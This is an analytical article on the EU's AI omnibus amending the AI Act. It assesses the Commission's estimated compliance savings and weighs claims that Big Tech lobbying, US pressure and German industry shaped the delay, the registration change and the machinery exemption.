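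The literacy figure assumes that 222,750 companies use AI and that each would save €1,000 a year. The number of companies comes from official statistics, but the €1,000 is little more than a guess. The Commission started from a survey in which 36 per cent of respondents put their yearly cost at €10,000 or less, then lowered that amount because large companies were overrepresented and many firms would train their staff anyway. The final law softened the duty instead of removing it, so companies will not save the full amount.

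The estimated saving from the delay is based on the yearly cost of complying with the high-risk rules, which the Commission had put at between €200 million and €600 million, including verification. It assumes that complying without standards would cost 34 per cent more, so the delay would save €68 million to €204 million a year. The 34 per cent is an average from a survey of companies in the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for firms preparing for the Act. Every percentage reported for the relevant survey question is a multiple of one-fifteenth, so as few as 15 companies may have answered it. The average also seems to count the 40 per cent who gave no figure as expecting no increase, which would make it too low if they did expect one.

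The Commission makes a clearer mistake by also counting this saving in 2029. Under its own proposal, all the high-risk duties would have started by August 2028, so in 2029 companies would face the same duties, with the same standards, whether or not the EU had delayed them. Without that year, even the highest total falls below €5 billion.

The smallest item is the registration of systems that their makers have declared exempt. The Commission assumed that 1,485 companies would each spend two and a half hours on it, at €40 an hour. Abolishing the requirement would have saved €148,500 a year across the EU.

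The Jacques Delors Centre objects that these figures count savings but not costs. Under the Better Regulation toolbox, officials should weigh cost savings against indirect costs and lost benefits. Without the registration entries, for instance, authorities might have had to spend more on finding the systems they were supposed to supervise. The estimate also leaves out what companies had already spent preparing for August 2026.

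## Was it a concession to Big Tech and the United States?

Critics who call the omnibus a capitulation usually claim that large technology companies benefit from it, that their lobbying shaped the text, and that pressure from the US government caused it. These claims need different evidence, because a company can gain from a change it never requested, or request a change that the Commission already had its own reasons to make.

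EDRi (2025), in *Commission's Digital Omnibus is a major rollback of EU digital protections*, made versions of all three claims on the day of the proposal. It wrote that Big Tech and European corporations stood "to gain significantly", that industry had enjoyed "privileged access" to decision-makers, and that the proposals played into the hands of the US administration. The last claim is weaker than saying that Washington caused the proposals.

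Agustín Reyna, BEUC's director general, called the proposal "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech", Armangau reported. Thierry Breton, the former commissioner responsible for the AI Act, said the push to unpick Europe's digital rules came from the United States. In *Why this was a good AND bad week for digital sovereignty*, the German Green MEP Alexandra Geese (2025) wrote that the delay gave in to "a small set of industry interests", and that parts of the Commission wrongly thought "bowing down to Trump" would make Europe independent.

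### Who gains

Geese argued that the package mainly benefits US and Chinese technology giants. Her main example, a plan to let companies train AI on Europeans' personal data, is part of the data omnibus, a separate proposal from the AI Act changes. EDRi also judged the two proposals together.

The gains from the AI omnibus are more widely spread. The delay helps anyone who makes or uses a high-risk system, including American sellers of hiring software but also European lift makers and banks that score borrowers. The rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to the largest AI developers, barely changed. The claim that the changes are "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech" is therefore too strong for this law, whether or not it fits the other one.

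A grace period of direct interest to the big developers got shorter before it became law. *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times, described a draft from early November 2025 that would have given makers of generative AI systems already on the market a one-year pause from the transparency rules. The proposal of 19 November gave them six months to start marking AI-generated content, and the final law gave them four.

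Virkkunen's reply, given on 19 November, is that she designed the package for start-ups and smaller firms, since big companies can afford to comply. In a speech to Parliament six days later, reproduced by the Partei des Fortschritts, she said the largest global companies could cope with red tape and differing national markets but "smaller businesses cannot".

Virkkunen has a point about costs, since a company with a large legal department can handle compliance documents that would take up much of a start-up's year. But only some of the measures, such as the simplified documentation and the lower maximum fines, depend on a company's size. The delay applies to everyone, so she has to defend it by citing the missing standards, which affect large and small firms alike.

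### What the lobbyists asked for

*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, makes the most detailed case for the second claim. It compares eight changes the Commission proposed across both omnibuses with papers that technology companies and their associations had submitted to the Commission and national governments. Seven of the changes closely match the industry's positions, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl think insurers' lobbying was decisive for the other change, on automated decisions under the GDPR.

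Three of the eight changes amend the AI Act, and all three match. DigitalEurope, Dot Europe, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and CCIA are trade associations that represent large technology companies.

| Change | What industry requested | What the Commission proposed | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk duties | CCIA and DigitalEurope: at least 12 months after the standards or guidance. Meta: pause the Act and reform it | 6 or 12 months after standards or other tools are available, with latest dates | Fixed dates in 2027 and 2028 |
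| Registering systems that makers declare harmless | Dot Europe: no registration. DigitalEurope: abolish all registration of AI systems | No registration | Registration, with a shorter entry |
| Using sensitive data to correct bias | Google and ITI: allow it for all AI systems and general-purpose models | Allow it beyond high-risk systems | Allowed more widely, on conditions |

The Commission's changes do resemble what the companies requested, but the method can't show how much influence the companies had. Starting from the changes and looking for companies that wanted them leaves out most of the requests that failed. Meta did not get the general pause it wanted, and DigitalEurope did not get the whole register removed. CCIA got neither the higher threshold it wanted for models with systemic risk nor a fix for what it considers the excessive reach of the Act's copyright provisions outside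 the EU, and it called for "bolder" action.

BDI (2026), the federation of German industry, also warned in February that without changes the proposal risked "adding complexity instead of reducing it". Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that by July industry thought the wider simplification drive was too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Industry's complaints are only modest evidence against the lobbying charge, because lobbyists who have won a lot still have reason to ask for more.

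The delay is weak evidence of whom the Commission listened to, because so many people wanted it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Several governments were already open to the idea. American companies also wanted a delay, but the Commission could have made the same decision without hearing from them.

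The proposal to drop registration is a better test of whether the Commission made a concession. Neither the missing standards nor the tiny saving explains why the Commission wanted this change, and Dot Europe had requested exactly that. Officials told to find savings might still have thought of it themselves. If companies did win this point in November, they lost most of it when Parliament and the Council restored the entry.

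Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* reports that the digital industry's yearly spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. The figures, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took from the EU's transparency register, cover every digital law, not only the AI Act. Friends of the Earth Europe's *Von der Leyen follows industry dictated shadow roadmap* reports that 40 per cent of the meetings held by commissioners' cabinet members were with individual companies, but that count covers all policy areas.

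Some of the more striking details about lobbying concern a later period or a different law. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted 38 meetings between Meta and far-right MEPs in the current parliamentary term, compared with one in the whole of the previous term. Four of them took place in a single week in December 2025, mostly with the digital omnibus on the agenda, but Virkkunen had already made her proposal by then. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) describes a large lobbying campaign with German and Irish support, but that campaign targets data protection.

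To settle the question for the AI omnibus, one would need to know who first suggested dropping the registration entry, and whether they did so before or after the Commission drafted the proposal. The consultation papers show only what companies wanted, but dated internal drafts and notes of meetings with companies could show this.

### Pressure from Washington

The best published evidence for the third claim is one sentence in the Financial Times report, in which a senior EU official said that Brussels had been "engaging" with Washington about changes to its digital rules, including the AI Act, as part of the simplification. The report also said officials were wary of provoking the White House because they feared for the trade deal agreed that August and for American intelligence and weapons supplies to Ukraine. Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025) reported that Meta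 and Alphabet, Google's owner, had been urging a pause for months.

The US government put pressure on the Commission, and the two discussed the AI Act. The official did not reveal what Washington requested or whether the Commission changed anything as a result. A Commission spokesperson said at the time that the EU remained "fully behind the AI Act and its objectives".

Virkkunen's best-known answer to American pressure came six weeks before the proposal. On 8 October 2025 she told Parliament that neither companies nor "other countries" could decide how the EU enforces its rules, and ended, "Europe decides for itself." She was talking about the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's laws on online platforms and on the market power of the largest ones. Her promise to enforce those laws doesn't contradict a decision to amend the AI Act, and it doesn't show that the AI omnibus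 was free of American influence. Later in the same debate she addressed the coming omnibus and denied any plan to "roll back or lower our standards".

The amendments fit poorly with the claim that the Act was rewritten to suit the United States. Such a rewrite would probably have started with the rules for general-purpose models, which apply directly to developers such as Google and Meta, but those duties hardly changed. American pressure may well have made the Commission more willing to reopen the Act. That would still be a concession, but it would differ from letting the United States choose the amendments and be much harder to trace in the text.

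### The hearing of 26 January

MEPs put these suspicions to the Commission at a hearing of Parliament's civil liberties committee. Andrews reports in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* that Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs leading the work on the proposal, said many of the changes mirrored requests from US technology companies. McNamara asked whether EU rules would now last only until "powerful lobby groups", or powerful countries outside the EU, questioned their benefit.

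Some governments had said they lacked the resources to enforce the Act on time, and McNamara also wondered how far the companies' demands lay behind those pleas. Any such influence would weaken the defence that governments wanted the delay too. Companies do sometimes lobby the Commission through national governments. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that Google sent the German government a paper in August 2025 asking for limits on people's right to obtain their own data, and that Germany lobbied the Commission to restrict that right. But this example concerns the GDPR, and the late standards gave governments their own reason to want more time for the AI Act.

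Renate Nikolay, deputy head of the Commission's digital department, answered that the changes followed months of consultation and that the Commission had listened to European businesses. She also pointed to the report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister. Her answer doesn't rule out American influence, because the large US companies belong to European trade associations such as DigitalEurope.

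Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish Socialist, said there had to be "a record of which kind of thinking" had led the Commission to revise laws that did not yet fully apply, so that it could show the reasoning was its own. According to Andrews, Nikolay replied that the missing standards showed the Act was heading for trouble, and that the Commission could either ignore this or deal with it. This is a sensible reason for a delay, but she gave it afterwards, and it is not the documentary record he requested.

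McNamara later steered the law through Parliament with Arba Kokalari, and by the summer he explained it much as Virkkunen did. In *Ireland's digital moment*, McNamara (2026) wrote that "a stark, practical crisis" had driven the proposal, because the standards would not be ready by August 2026. He still criticised the method, writing that omnibus laws can "quietly erode hard-won protections under intense lobbying pressure" and that this one had come without an impact assessment.

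His later view carries some weight because he had voiced the suspicion himself and then spent months negotiating the text, but he was also defending a law he had helped to write. The two positions are compatible, since the standards were late and companies could have used the opportunity to ask for other things.

### Virkkunen and the April trilogue

The most personal accusation against Virkkunen is that she took sides in the talks that failed in the early hours of 29 April 2026. In such talks the Commission is supposed to help Parliament and the Council reach a compromise. Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), a press release from the Green group in Parliament, alleges that after 12 hours she proposed halting the talks for two weeks "instead of being an honest broker". The Greens also say that Kokalari, of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP),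 had by then been delaying for hours on orders from the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen.

The talks had stalled over AI in products. Parliament wanted to move every product law in Section A of Annex I to Section B, so that the AI Act would no longer apply directly to AI in machines, medical devices, toys and other products. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the Council had refused to weaken the rules on industrial AI a few days earlier. Agence Europe reported that Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary were among the governments opposed.

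Germany was on Parliament's side. On 19 April Merz promised at the Hanover industrial fair to push for exempting industrial AI, where possible, from a "regulatory straightjacket", according to Reuters' *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026). Two days later the medical technology company Siemens Healthineers sent the German digital ministry a letter titled *Bitte um Unterstützung im Trilog zum AI Act* ("Request for support in the trilogue on the AI Act", 2026), which is in the German parliament's lobbying register.

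ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, wrote in *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026) that 48 trade associations supported the move. They wanted a single testing process with the same level of protection, so that manufacturers would not have to certify one product twice. Bracy reports in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped negotiate the original Act, replied that moving everything would split one set of rules into "twelve separate compliance logics".

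Kokalari gave a different account of the night, saying that Parliament had a strong mandate for simplification and needed more time, and that it was the Council that had to show it was serious about cutting overlapping rules. Virkkunen told a press conference on 5 May that she was "very confident" of a solution in the talks and that both sides were "very committed" to finding one, according to Agence Europe. Those remarks did not address the Greens' accusation.

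The Greens' negotiators took part in the talks, so their statement that Virkkunen proposed the pause deserves to be taken seriously, though they lost the argument that night. Her motive is harder to judge. She belongs to the same political family as Kokalari and Merz, which makes the suspicion understandable. But a neutral mediator might also propose a break after 12 hours if neither side would move. A record of who proposed what, and when, would help here too.

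The pause gave Germany time to look for a compromise. On 30 April its state secretary for digital affairs, Markus Richter, recommended moving industrial products out of Section A and leaving the others there. In a letter after the deadlock, industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, urged the Commission not to pursue even that change. The deal of 7 May moved only machinery. ZVEI had also named radio equipment and medical devices as priorities, but both stayed under the Act's direct rules, so Siemens Healthineers' sector did not get the exemption.

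Kim van Sparrentak, the Dutch MEP who negotiated for the Greens in the internal market committee, said after the failed talks that "Big Tech is probably popping champagne". In the same statement she blamed the tech lobby and "a handful of German companies who are lagging behind". For the machinery change, the evidence points much more clearly to the German companies. They and their associations campaigned openly for it, the German chancellor backed it, and they got part of what they wanted in the law.
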